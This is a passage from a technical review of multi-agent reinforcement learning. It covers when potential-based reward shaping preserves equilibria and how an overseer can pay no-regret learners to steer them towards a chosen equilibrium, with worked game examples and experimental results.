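| Bad potential | 5 for $s_1$, 10 for $s_2$, 15 for $s_5$ | Best equilibrium about 0% of the time; agents play safe |
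| Bonuses that are not potential-based | 5, 10 and 30 for entering $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_5$ | Agents mismatch |

The bad potential gave the mismatch state the highest value, but the agents didn't settle there. The equivalence with starting values may explain why they played safe instead. They behaved as if they initially believed $s_5$ was worth 15 and $s_4$ nothing. They then received −10 each time they mismatched, and probably gave up on $s_2$ before they had learned to match. The plain bonuses, by contrast, changed the game. Excluding the $s_1$ bonus, which is the same on every path, mismatching earned −10 + 10 + 30 = 30, matching earned 20 and playing safe earned 9.

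The agents with the bad potential converged after about 10,000 episodes, while those without shaping took 29,000 and did better. Fast convergence therefore did not indicate a good potential.

Whether a potential is "good" or "bad" also depends on how the agents learn. Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with a safe payoff of 5, a learning rate of 0.5, and runs of only 500 episodes in which exploration gradually declined. The lower safe payoff reduces the required probability of matching from 0.95 to 0.75, yet agents without shaping reached the best equilibrium less than 10% of the time. The potential that favoured mismatching did better on average than the one that favoured matching. Devlin explains that it drew the agents into $s_2$ more often, where they learned that matching was rewarded. Even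 potentials that changed at random throughout training worked better than no shaping, while a potential that favoured the safe path always led to it. None of these agents settled on mismatching, so the theorem held. But a designer can't tell from the potentials alone which equilibrium they will produce, and has to test them with the learning settings the agents will use.

Shaping one agent can be enough to affect the others. Babes and colleagues call their version social reward shaping. They gave one Q-learner potentials based on Pavlov, the strategy that cooperates after a round in which both agents made the same move. Each potential is the long-run value of a state when both agents play Pavlov. Without exploration and at $\gamma=0.9$, it is 30 after matching moves. After different moves it is 28, because both agents defect once, for a payoff of 1, and then cooperate for ever. The partner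 was an ordinary Q-learner. These are the learner's average payoffs per round at the end of 1,000 runs:

| Learner | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without shaping | 1.51 | 2.78 | 2.92 |
| With shaping | 2.25 | 2.79 | 2.81 |

The medians were almost the same, and shaping slightly lowered the 75th percentile. Shaping improved the worst runs, so a designer who looked only at typical runs would have missed the benefit. Babes and colleagues describe the result as consistent cooperation, but a quarter of the runs with shaping still averaged 2.25 or less.

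Against a partner that always cooperated, the shaped learner learned to defect and averaged 3.97, the same as an ordinary Q-learner, so shaping had not made it more cooperative in general. The theorem predicts this, since shaping leaves the best response to a fixed partner unchanged.

### Potentials at the end of an episode

The equilibrium proof assumes that play continues for ever, so that the agent gives back every potential it receives. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens when an episode stops after $N$ steps. The return with shaping is

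$$U^{\Phi}=U+\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials between the two ends cancel as before. But the agent never leaves $s_N$, so it keeps that state's potential. Because its actions influence where the episode ends, this extra term can change which policy is best. In Grześ's single-agent example, one final state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Entering the first earns $1000\gamma$ and entering the second earns $100+10\gamma$. The agent wrongly chooses the first whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

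The same error can create a new equilibrium. Grześ cut the coordination game to two steps, so that it stops in $s_4$, $s_5$ or $s_6$, and gave the mismatch state $s_5$ a large potential $M$ and all other states a potential of zero. At $\gamma=1$ the outcomes are worth:

| Outcome | Without shaping | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 10 | 10 |
| Mismatch | −10 | M − 10 |
| Play safe | 9 | 9 |

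A mismatch is an equilibrium only if neither agent gains by switching to the other's action, which requires $M-10 \geq 10$, and agent 1 does not prefer the safe path, which requires $M-10 \geq 9$. Any potential $M$ above 20 satisfies both conditions strictly. It also destroys the original equilibria, because two matching agents would each gain by switching, and agent 1 would gain by leaving the safe path for a mismatch. An unwanted equilibrium already appears at $M=18$. If both agents choose at random in $s_2$, they earn $M/2$ on average, which is then at least as much as the safe payoff, and neither gains by deviating.

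Devlin and Kudenko's experiment could not have exposed this problem. Their episodes had a third step that returned the agents to $s_1$, so the agents lost the potential they had gained at $s_5$. Even without that step, a potential of 15 was too small to create a new equilibrium.

Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whichever state an episode ends. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Devlin gets the same effect by adding a move at the end of each episode to an absorbing state, which the agents never leave and which has zero potential. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) also limits the single-agent guarantee to tasks that never end or have an absorbing state. Setting the last shaping reward to zero, as Grześ had once proposed, isn't enough because the agent then keeps the potential of the second-to-last state.

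The leftover term shrinks as episodes get longer if $\gamma$ is below 1, but not if $\gamma=1$. At $\gamma=0.99$, it is 98% of the final potential after two steps and about 4% after 324 steps.

When a time limit cuts off an episode, the correct final potential depends on the learner. Some learners treat the episode as finished, and for them the last potential has to be zero. Others bootstrap, which means they add an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. For them the potential should stay, because the learner's estimate for the last state is already lower by that amount. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, count a time limit as an ending and set the potential to zero. They trained a learner on a grid where each step gave a reward of −1, with potentials shifted to offset that penalty. With initial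 estimates of zero and $\gamma=0.95$, the shift lowered every potential by 20, and the agent recovered those 20 points wherever its episode ended. In some runs it kept returning to a state where the time limit had cut off an earlier episode, and did not learn to reach the goal before training ended.

Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode can also make dying look attractive temporarily. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained an agent to cross a grid in which stepping into lava ends the episode. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava raised the potential from −0.5 to 0 and gave a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave about 0.12. The shaping rewards sum to the same amount over a whole episode whether the agent dies or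 reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy. But the agent has to learn this, and the potential based on straight-line distance more than doubled the number of deaths early in training. Policy invariance therefore does not protect against harmful behaviour during learning.

### Discount factors that don't match

The shaping reward has to use the agent's own discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose that the overseer uses $\gamma'$ instead. Its payment splits into the correct one and a remainder:

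$$\gamma'\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)=\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)+(\gamma'-\gamma)\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

The first part telescopes. The second adds the following residue to the agent's return:

$$\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t(\gamma'-\gamma)\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

This sum depends on every state the agent visits. With $\gamma'=1$ and $\gamma=0.95$, the agent in effect earns 5% of a state's potential each time it enters or remains in that state. If it stays forever in a state with a potential of 10, the residue is $0.05\cdot10/(1-0.95)=10$, the whole potential. The agent collects 92% of this in the first 50 steps.

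The residue can create new equilibria. Suppose agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma discount at 0.95, and the overseer assigns a potential of 30 to mutual cooperation and uses a discount factor of 1. The residue then adds $0.05\cdot30=1.5$ to each agent's payoff for every round of mutual cooperation. Against a partner that always cooperates, cooperating is now worth 4.5 and defecting is worth 4. Unconditional cooperation by both agents is therefore an equilibrium, though it is not one in the base game. An overseer may welcome that result, but a potential placed on a bad state by mistake would add reward to that state in the same way.

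In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) used these two factors. They trained up to eight agents to carry items between machines in a simulated factory, with penalties for collisions and other violations. They acknowledged that the theorem requires equal factors but judged the effect of the mismatch negligible in practice, citing a scenario in which both factors were 1. That scenario also added an emergency signal and a final state with zero potential, so it doesn't isolate the effect of unequal factors.

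Ritz and colleagues' design has a more basic problem as a test of invariance, because it left out the base rewards and rewarded the agents only for changes in potential. If the discount factors had matched and the final potential had been zero, every policy would have had a return of $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the agents would have had no reason to finish a task. In the scenarios with a mismatch, the incentive to work therefore came from the terms that the overseer must eliminate for the theorem to apply. The rewards reduced violations, but they acted as ordinary task rewards, so the experiments provide no evidence that a mismatch is harmless to an overseer that wants to preserve the base game.

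An overseer that didn't build the agents may not know their discount factors, which may differ between agents. Devlin shows that an action lasting $k$ time steps requires $\gamma^k$ in place of $\gamma$. Rewards written by language models may lack the correction altogether. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) didn't require it of its generated rewards and doesn't claim policy invariance for them. Some of those rewards also penalised stagnation.

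The overseer can detect these errors in its own records. For each episode, it adds up the shaping rewards, discounted with the agents' factor, and then adds $\Phi(s_0)$. The total should be zero if the final potential is zero. If the total is instead $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, the final potential was not zero, which is correct only for a learner that bootstraps at a time limit. If the total depends on the states along the way, either the discount factor is wrong or the potential changed between entering a state and leaving it.

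### Neural networks and partial views

Shaping can pass this test and still fail to help a neural network. The proof concerns total returns, but a network learns from individual rewards, short stretches of experience and its own imperfect estimates. A correct shaping reward can be written as

$$F(s,s')=\big(\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big)+(\gamma-1)\Phi(s')$$

The first part rewards progress. The second is positive when potentials are negative, so an agent can earn a small reward for standing still. At a potential of −1 and $\gamma=0.99$, this reward is 0.01 per step, or 3.24 over the 324 steps of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's time limit, while the reward for reaching the goal was at most 1. Discounting and the other shaping rewards cancel the gain from standing still over the whole episode, but PPO, the learning method they used, also responds to rewards over shorter stretches and rescales rewards by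 their typical size.

Adding a constant to every non-terminal potential changes the second part without changing the best policy, but it can greatly affect learning. Müller and Kudenko found that even with the optimal value function as a perfect potential, a Q-learner on a 25-by-25 grid failed to converge within 100,000 steps if its initial estimates were all 1 or all −1. It converged quickly when the estimates were all zero. Under this potential, the best actions have a shaped value of exactly zero and all others are negative. A learner that starts at 1 has to try every action, while one that starts at −1 may settle on the first mediocre action that turns out better than −1.

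A designer can correct for bad starting values in a table by shifting the potentials. This is harder with a network, because its initial estimates are random and training on one state changes its estimates for others. Müller and Kudenko also tested shifts on networks that learned to balance a pole on a cart. Shifts that raised the reward for each step left performance close to zero, probably because final states must have a potential of zero. At $\gamma=0.99$, adding 1 to every step's reward requires lowering every other potential by 100, so the agent receives 100 when it drops the pole.

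*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) identifies other parts of modern training systems that can affect the guarantees, including reward normalisation and replay buffers. Normalisation divides rewards by a running estimate of their size. If that estimate doubles between the time an agent enters a state and the time it leaves, a potential that added 10 to the reward on entry subtracts only 5 on exit. Replay buffers store past experience for reuse. When potentials change, a stored shaping reward may reflect the old potentials while the network's current estimates reflect the new ones.

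Partial observation does not by itself invalidate the theorem. The potentials cancel along every path, whatever the agents can see, so the comparison between any two given policies stays the same. But learning can become harder, because with shaping the network has to estimate the original value minus the potential, and two places that look identical to the agent can have different potentials.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested agents that saw only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 area around themselves. In the lava task, a potential based on the shortest open path sped up learning with both views, while one based on straight-line distance did no better than no shaping. In a task with walls instead of lava, some agents with the smaller view and the shortest-path potential moved in loops and never learned. The researchers suspected that the reward for standing still caused the loops, so they shifted the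 potentials to turn it into a penalty, but the loops remained and their cause is still unknown.

These were single-agent tests. Abboud and Gal tested groups of agents that each saw part of a crowded grid, using a potential based on distance that ignored obstacles. With 16 independent learners, the total base reward at the end of training was about 1,307 with the potential and 1,213 without it, with a standard deviation of about 80 in each case. Collisions on new maps were about as frequent with the potential as without it. Both studies suggest that potentials that ignore obstacles help little, even when they are safe.

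In games with private information, shaping rewards can also reveal what an agent isn't supposed to know. Suppose an overseer bases its potentials on every player's cards. A player that remembers its rewards could infer the others' hands and adopt strategies that were impossible in the base game. The proof compares policies that use the same information, so it doesn't rule out these new equilibria. The overseer can avoid the problem by basing each agent's potential only on what that agent observes, or by preventing the agent's policy from using the rewards to choose actions.

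### Stopping before the agents have settled

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that the theorem covers which policies are optimal but not how fast agents learn them, and that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. If training stops after a fixed budget, the agents may end up with a policy that they would eventually have abandoned. With several agents, more training may not help, because they may already have reached an equilibrium that none of them has a reason to leave.

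A reward curve that levels off is not a reliable signal to stop training. In Abboud and Gal's experiments, the *ARMS* agents that oscillated for lack of exploration collected more base reward than agents trained with the other methods, but they rarely reached their destinations. A group of 16 independent learners reached about one destination in every two episodes of 256 steps, compared with about eight per episode when the group explored more. The base game gave an agent a reward of 0.01 each time it entered a waypoint on its route, so it could collect reward by moving back and forth. Potential-based shaping would have preserved that incentive along with the rest of the base game.

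## Paying agents to reach a chosen equilibrium

Potential-based shaping can't remove bad equilibria, so an overseer that wants the agents to reach a particular equilibrium has to add a different kind of reward. Suppose the overseer knows the base game, fixes its payment rule in advance, and can pay the agents but not fine them. How much it has to pay then depends mainly on whether the outcome it wants is already an equilibrium of the base game. If it is, the average payment per round can shrink towards zero; otherwise, the overseer has to keep paying.

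### Promises that never fall due

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011; first published in 2004) studies an outsider whose only power is to promise payments. The outsider can't change the rules, forbid actions or collect money from the agents. It has to observe what they do, and they have to believe that it will pay. The only assumption about the agents' rationality is that they avoid dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

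In one of their examples, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider, and sharing a provider halves its value. The payoffs to agents 1 and 2 are:

| | Agent 2 uses fast | Agent 2 uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 uses fast | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1 uses slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

To get the agents to use different providers, the overseer promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both use the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both use the slow one. Agent 1 now does better on the fast provider whatever agent 2 does. It gets 13 instead of 4 if agent 2 uses the fast provider, and 6 instead of 2 if agent 2 uses the slow one. Agent 2 likewise does better on the slow provider, getting 4 instead of 3 if agent 1 uses the fast one, and 12 instead of 6 if agent 1 uses the slow one. So agent 1 uses the fast provider, agent 2 uses the slow one, and the overseer pays nothing because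 both payments require the agents to use the same provider.

The same method works for any target $z$ that assigns one action $z_i$ to each agent. For every combination of the other agents' actions, the overseer promises agent $i$ enough to make $z_i$ at least as good as its best alternative. Only one of these promises costs money once the agents reach the target, namely the one for the case in which all the others also play their part. The lowest possible cost per round is therefore

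$$k(z)=\sum_{i}\max_{a_i}\big(u_i(a_i,z_{-i})-u_i(z_i,z_{-i})\big)$$

Each term is the most that agent $i$ could gain by deviating alone from the target. Every term is zero if the target is a Nash equilibrium, and otherwise at least one is positive. Monderer and Tennenholtz conclude that an overseer can obtain a pure outcome, one without randomisation, at zero cost if and only if that outcome is a Nash equilibrium. The promises protect each agent in case the others haven't yet moved to the target, and once everyone has, the equilibrium holds without payments.

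Finding the cheapest promises is harder when the overseer would accept any outcome from a larger set. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

### A stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Take these payoffs to the agent choosing the row:

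| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. Stag is the better choice only if the other agent hunts it with a probability above 3/4, so learners that start out uncertain about each other tend to settle on hare. Suppose the overseer promises $3+\alpha$ to an agent that hunts stag alone, and $\alpha$ to each agent when both hunt stag:

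| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 + α | 3 + α |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

Stag is now strictly dominant for any positive $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the overseer promises 3.1 to a lone stag hunter but pays only 0.1 per agent in each round at the target. This small bonus removes the equilibrium in which both agents hunt hare. With $\alpha=0$, the overseer would pay nothing at the target and stag would still be weakly dominant, but an agent whose partner hunts hare would earn 3 either way, so learners could stay in the hare equilibrium.

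In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, the formula for $k(z)$ gives a payment of 1 per agent for mutual cooperation, or 2 per round, and this amount never falls. The overseer can't sustain cooperation between no-regret learners by paying less, because their regret would grow with every round they cooperated. Over 10,000 rounds, it pays the pair at least about 20,000. It can't switch to the cheaper fines because it has no power to take rewards away.

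*A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) finds that an overseer that combines payments with signals to the agents about an uncertain state of the world still needs constant payments to succeed in all games.

The players can sometimes make the payments themselves. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024), players use learning agents that minimise regret, and can pay one another. If the agents are heading for an outcome with a lower total payoff than some Nash equilibrium, at least one player can profit by paying the others until the agents reach that equilibrium.

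### Steering no-regret learners

Agents that learn by trial and error don't know in advance which action is dominant. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* adapts the promises to work on any no-regret learners. The overseer needs to know the game and an upper bound on the agents' regret.

Scale the base rewards to lie between 0 and 1. In a one-shot game with a pure equilibrium as the target, the overseer pays agent $i$

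$$p_i=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if every agent plays its target action}\\ 1+\alpha & \text{if agent } i \text{ does but some other agent does not}\\ 0 & \text{if agent } i \text{ does not}\end{cases}$$

In the first case, no compensation is necessary because the target is an equilibrium. In the second case, the 1 covers the most agent $i$ could lose because others deviated. The target action therefore earns at least $\alpha$ more than any other action in every round, whatever the others do.

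The rest of the proof uses the definition of regret. Suppose that agent $i$ plays something other than its target action in a share $\delta_i$ of the rounds. Had it always played the target action, it would have earned at least $\alpha\delta_i$ more per round. Its average regret is therefore at least $\alpha\delta_i$. If $\rho$ is an upper bound on every agent's average regret, then

$$\delta_i\le\frac{\rho}{\alpha}$$

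The overseer pays agent $i$ at most $\alpha$ per round, plus 1 in each round in which one of the other $n-1$ agents strays. Its average payment to that agent is at most

$$\alpha+(n-1)\frac{\rho}{\alpha}$$

A larger bonus keeps the agents closer to the target but requires larger payments once they are there. The bound is smallest at $\alpha=\sqrt{(n-1)\rho}$. The average regret of standard algorithms falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, so both the average payment and the share of rounds off target fall as $T^{-1/4}$.

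The stag hunt shows what such a rate means in practice. Suppose that each agent's total regret is at most $2\sqrt{T}$ in the payoff units of the table. With the promises of $3+\alpha$ and $\alpha$, the average payment to each agent is at most $\alpha+6/(\alpha\sqrt{T})$. Choosing the best $\alpha$ for each horizon gives these upper bounds:

| Rounds | α | Rounds spent hunting hare | Average payment per agent | Total payment per agent |
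|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 0.245 | 8.2% | 0.49 | 4,900 |
| 1 million | 0.077 | 2.6% | 0.15 | 155,000 |
| 100 million | 0.024 | 0.8% | 0.05 | 4.9 million |

The average payment falls while the total keeps growing. In the prisoner's dilemma, by comparison, 100 million rounds of cooperation would require paying each agent about 100 million.

### Why the total budget has to grow

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* proves that no fixed total payment is enough for every time horizon if the guarantee has to cover all no-regret learners. An overseer who needs that guarantee therefore can't plan to spend a fixed sum on moving the agents and nothing afterwards.

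The stag hunt illustrates the argument. Suppose the overseer has a total budget $B$ and both agents hunt hare. This stops being an equilibrium only in rounds when the overseer promises some agent more than 3 for hunting stag alone. Suppose that in such a round, that agent hunts stag alone and collects the payment while the other hunts hare. The budget covers fewer than $B/3$ such payments. In all other rounds both agents hunt hare, which is an equilibrium of the game with that round's payments, so those rounds add no regret. If individual payments are capped, the agents' total regret stays bounded and their average regret goes to zero. The agents are therefore no-regret learners, even though they hunt hare in all but finitely many rounds.

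These agents are contrived, and ordinary learning algorithms are unlikely to behave this way. But an overseer that knows only that its agents have no regret can't rule them out. A budget that grows with the horizon can make them respond to the bonus. With $\alpha$ proportional to $T^{-1/4}$, an agent that ignores the bonus throughout forgoes a total bonus proportional to $T^{3/4}$. For large enough $T$, this exceeds the regret of order $T^{1/2}$ that it can accumulate, so it has to respond.

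### When the overseer sees only the path of play

Many games have several moves, chance events and private information. Game theorists draw them as trees and call them extensive-form games. In a card game, an observer sees what a player did with the cards it held, but not what it would have done with different cards.

If the overseer can read the agents' full strategies, the earlier approach still works. The overseer pays each agent a small bonus for following the target and compensates it for other agents' deviations, so that its incentives are the same as if all the others had followed the target. No single payment has to exceed 3, and the rate is again $T^{-1/4}$.

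The overseer's position is much weaker if it can base payments only on the path that play actually took. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* proves that no constant limit on the payment per round then works for all games. The proof uses a stag hunt with $n$ players, each of whom chooses stag or hare without knowing which of two situations it is in:

- **Alone.** Each player has a probability of $1/(n+1)$ of being the only one to choose. It earns 1/2 for hare and nothing for stag.
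- **Joint hunt.** With the remaining probability of $1/(n+1)$, all players choose in turn, beginning with a random one. The first to choose hare ends the hunt, and nobody earns anything. If all choose stag, each earns 1.

The target is the best equilibrium, in which everyone chooses stag, but everyone choosing hare is also an equilibrium. Suppose everyone is choosing hare. A player that switches to stag loses 1/2 whenever it is alone, and the overseer has to make up for this loss. If it pays the player for choosing stag when alone, it has to keep making that payment at the target. The only other time it sees this player choose stag is when the player goes first in a joint hunt. It could pay a bonus when someone else then chooses hare, which would cost nothing at the target because nobody chooses hare there. But this happens $n$ times less often than being alone, so the bonus has to exceed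 $n/2$. With 100 players, the overseer would have to offer more than 50 in a game whose rewards never exceed 1. For any limit on payments, the overseer therefore cannot steer the players to the target if there are enough of them, even if they have no regret at all.

The overseer can still succeed if the maximum payment grows with the horizon $T$. Its rule, TrajectorySteer, pays $\alpha$ to every agent if all of them followed the target along the observed path. If any agent deviated, it pays a larger amount $P$ to each agent that didn't and nothing to the rest. $P$ grows as $T^{1/8}$ and $\alpha$ shrinks as $T^{-1/8}$.

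The proof is harder because these payments don't make the target dominant, so whether an agent should follow can depend on whether the others do. A large $P$ makes it rare for two agents to deviate together, because each could have collected $P$ by following while the other deviated. An agent that considers deviating therefore faces others who almost always follow. Since the target is an equilibrium, the agent gains nothing by deviating against them, and the bonus $\alpha$ makes following strictly better.

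### Mixed targets and targets found along the way

Payments alone can't bring agents to every equilibrium in which they randomise. Suppose two agents earn 1 each for choosing the same action and −1 each for choosing different ones, and every match harms a third party. Matches are least frequent in the equilibrium where both agents choose each action with equal probability. But no-regret learners can match in every round in which matching is an equilibrium. To prevent this, the overseer has to offer so much that it pays a substantial amount in every round.

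The overseer can solve the problem by giving advice. It tosses a separate coin for each agent and privately recommends an action based on the result. An agent learns nothing from its recommendation about what the other agent will do, so if it expects the other to follow, it earns zero on average whichever action it takes and loses nothing by following. "Follow the recommendation" is a single pure strategy in the game with advice, and the overseer can steer the agents to it with the payments described above. The same method reaches every Bayes-correlated equilibrium, meaning every outcome that an overseer can achieve with recommendations that no agent gains by disobeying. These equilibria include all mixed Nash equilibria.

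An overseer may also know what it values without knowing which equilibrium is best. Computing the best one in advance can be slow in a large game, so *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* also gives a method that searches for the target while steering. The overseer runs its own no-regret algorithm over rules for giving advice. Each rule's score rises with the overseer's objective and falls with the amount agents could gain by disobeying. The method assumes that the overseer sees full strategies, and its rate is slower:

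| What the overseer sees | Target | Average payment | Distance from the target | Rounds needed to halve the payment bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full strategies | Known | $T^{-1/4}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ | 16 times as many |
| Full strategies | Computed along the way | $T^{-1/6}$ | $T^{-1/6}$ | 64 times as many |
| Path of play | Known | $T^{-1/8}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ | 256 times as many |

One-shot games belong in the first two rows even if the overseer sees only the actions, because the actions are then the whole path.

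### Experiments with steering

These rates are worst-case bounds, and the learners in the paper's experiments were much easier to steer. The experiments used four standard test games: three-player poker with a tiny deck, a smuggling game with bribes, Battleship on two-by-two grids, and a contest between two drivers for ride requests. All agents learned with CFR+, a no-regret algorithm developed for poker. The overseer computed the best equilibrium in advance, gave advice, and saw only the path of play. It paid nothing in the first 10 rounds, to make the effect of the payments visible.

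The agents moved towards the target in every game. In most cases, a constant $P$ of 8 or less was enough to bring them exactly to the equilibrium in a finite number of rounds, although the theory requires $P$ to grow. The experimenters also compared payment levels in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : 8 and found that higher levels made the agents converge faster but cost more.

In a separate demonstration with a small stag hunt, pairs of learners without payments reached the worst equilibrium from three of four starting points. The fourth starting point was close to the best equilibrium. With payments that vanished over time, the learners reached the best equilibrium instead.

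The experiments tested only one algorithm in most games, so they don't show how other no-regret learners would respond. They also departed from the theory by adjusting $\alpha$ during the run according to how far the agents still were from the target, because the values in the proofs were too extreme for practical use. The agents' behavior therefore affected their later bonuses. CFR+ doesn't account for this effect, but a far-sighted agent could.

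The guarantee assumes that the agents have no regret, but it assumes nothing about their foresight. Agents that plan ahead may accept regret if that increases their long-run reward, and they may resist the overseer together. In the game with two service providers, agents that alternate between both using the fast provider and both using the slow one average 7.5 each, instead of 6 and 4 at the target, and the overseer pays 10 every round.

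### When the overseer doesn't know the payoffs

An overseer that doesn't know the agents' payoffs can't tell which outcomes are equilibria or how much compensation to promise. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that the overseer can learn what it needs from how the agents respond to payments. It can learn only the differences between an agent's payoffs for its own actions, but those are enough to determine the equilibria.

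Raising the payment for an action until the agent switches to it can fail, because a no-regret learner doesn't have to respond at once. If it has done better than every fixed action by a total of $K$, it can ignore its incentives for about the next $K$ rounds and still have no regret. Zhang and colleagues instead have the overseer play a zero-sum game against the agent, choosing payments to minimise the total reward, including payments, that the agent tries to maximise. In equilibrium the payments offset the differences in reward between the agent's actions, so the overseer can estimate those differences from the average payments. To learn them with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the overseer needs a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ and polynomial in the number of joint actions.

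Zhang and colleagues also allow payments that never vanish, provided the overseer gains more from them than they cost. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation raises the agents' total base reward by 4 per round and costs the overseer 2, so an overseer that values that total should keep paying. Their overseer doesn't know the payoffs in advance, but its average value is within order $T^{-1/4}$ of the best that any overseer could guarantee against no-regret agents.

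The power to pay matters here. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) studies a leader that influences a learner only through its own moves. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a leader can't in general learn the follower's payoffs unless further conditions hold or it knows details of the follower's algorithm.

In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) solved a problem that the original steering paper left open. Their overseer doesn't know the payoffs, sees only the path of play, and computes the target along the way. It learns the payoffs by a version of the search that Zhang and colleagues rejected. In a one-shot game, it offers a payment for one action over many rounds. If the agent chooses that action at least three-quarters of the time, the payment is roughly enough to offset the action's disadvantage, and if the agent chooses it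 at most a quarter of the time, the payment is too small. Anything in between is inconclusive, so the overseer tests two payment levels, at least one of which is far enough from the true value to give a clear answer.

To prevent earlier payments from affecting the result, the overseer attaches a new label to each test, and the agents start learning from scratch for each label. In the complete algorithm, the overseer uses about $T^{3/4}$ of the first $T$ rounds for tests, or about 1,000 of the first 10,000. It steers in the remaining rounds, with average payments of order $T^{-1/8}$ and a distance from the target of order $T^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. These rates match those for an overseer that knows the game.

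In 20 runs of a stag hunt, the agents began to follow the overseer's recommendations after the first few updates. Outcomes improved more slowly because the early recommendations were close to random. In ten runs of two-player poker, the payments and both measures of error fell over 50,000 steering rounds after an initial transition.

The main weakness is the assumption that agents start afresh under each new label. If a neural network carried over what it learned under one label to the next, its response to a new payment would again depend on earlier payments. Yorulmaz and Başar list relaxing this assumption as an open problem. Their algorithm also tests payoffs for every combination of the agents' complete strategies, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

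*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) studies very large populations. In a mean-field game (MFG), an agent's reward depends on how the whole population is distributed over states and actions, so the overseer doesn't have to track how each agent affects every other. In the paper, the overseer doesn't know the rewards or the transition probabilities. In each round it observes the population's distribution and the path of one randomly chosen agent. It has to pay agents to explore before it knows which outcomes are possible.

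Widmer and colleagues assume that agents have low regret over every stretch of rounds, not only over the whole run. Under this stronger condition, an agent can't ignore a new payment rule for long just because it did well earlier. They prove that the population's average shortfall from the best outcome goes to zero. The average cost approaches that of a baseline that keeps the target stable by offsetting the differences in the agents' own rewards. That baseline can require payments in every round, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

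### When the overseer doesn't know the learning rule

Some learners don't satisfy the no-regret condition, and an overseer that knows more about how its agents learn may not need it. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, consider agents whose next policy depends only on their current policy and the current rewards:

$$\pi_{t+1}\sim f(\,\cdot\mid\pi_t,\;r+u_t)$$

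Here $r$ is the base reward, $u_t$ is the overseer's payment rule at step $t$, and $f$ is the learning rule. Such agents are called Markovian, and they include many gradient-based learners. The overseer knows the game and has a list of possible learning rules, but it doesn't know which one is correct. It can practise on simulated agents but has only one attempt with the real ones. It aims for a good final policy at a reasonable total cost, whereas the no-regret results concern average play.

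In one experiment, two agents played a stag hunt for 500 steps. Their average learning rate was either 0.7 or 1.0, and the overseer didn't know which. Huang and colleagues trained one payment strategy for each rate and a third that inferred the rate from the agents' behaviour. Success meant coming within 0.01 of the best outcome:

| Strategy | Slow learners: success | Slow learners: cost | Fast learners: success | Fast learners: cost |
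|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Trained for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Infers the learning rate | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

An overseer that overestimated the learning rate usually failed, while one that underestimated it succeeded but overpaid. Inferring the rate saved about a quarter of the cost with fast learners. With slow learners, it cost about the same as the strategy trained for them but was less reliable. A designer who cares more about reliability than cost would do better here to assume slow learners.

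The total cost was at most about 11 over 500 steps, or roughly 0.02 per step. Knowing the learning rule makes such a small, finite total possible. In this stag hunt, an agent prefers stag once its partner hunts it with probability above 2/3. Once both agents pass that point, gradient learners continue towards stag without payments. The proof that no fixed budget suffices relied on agents that return to hare as soon as the money runs out, which these learners don't do.

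A second experiment came closer to modeling agents that exploit the overseer. Ten agents had no rewards of their own, and the overseer benefited only if all of them chose the same particular action. Some were "avaricious", meaning they learned more slowly when payments exceeded a threshold, which could prolong the payments. Each agent had one of three types, giving 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 combinations. Huang and colleagues trained an exploration strategy that identified the types with nearly 100% accuracy after 30 steps, while random exploration took more than 300. The overseer steered the agents almost as well as one that had known their types from the start, and at a similar cost.

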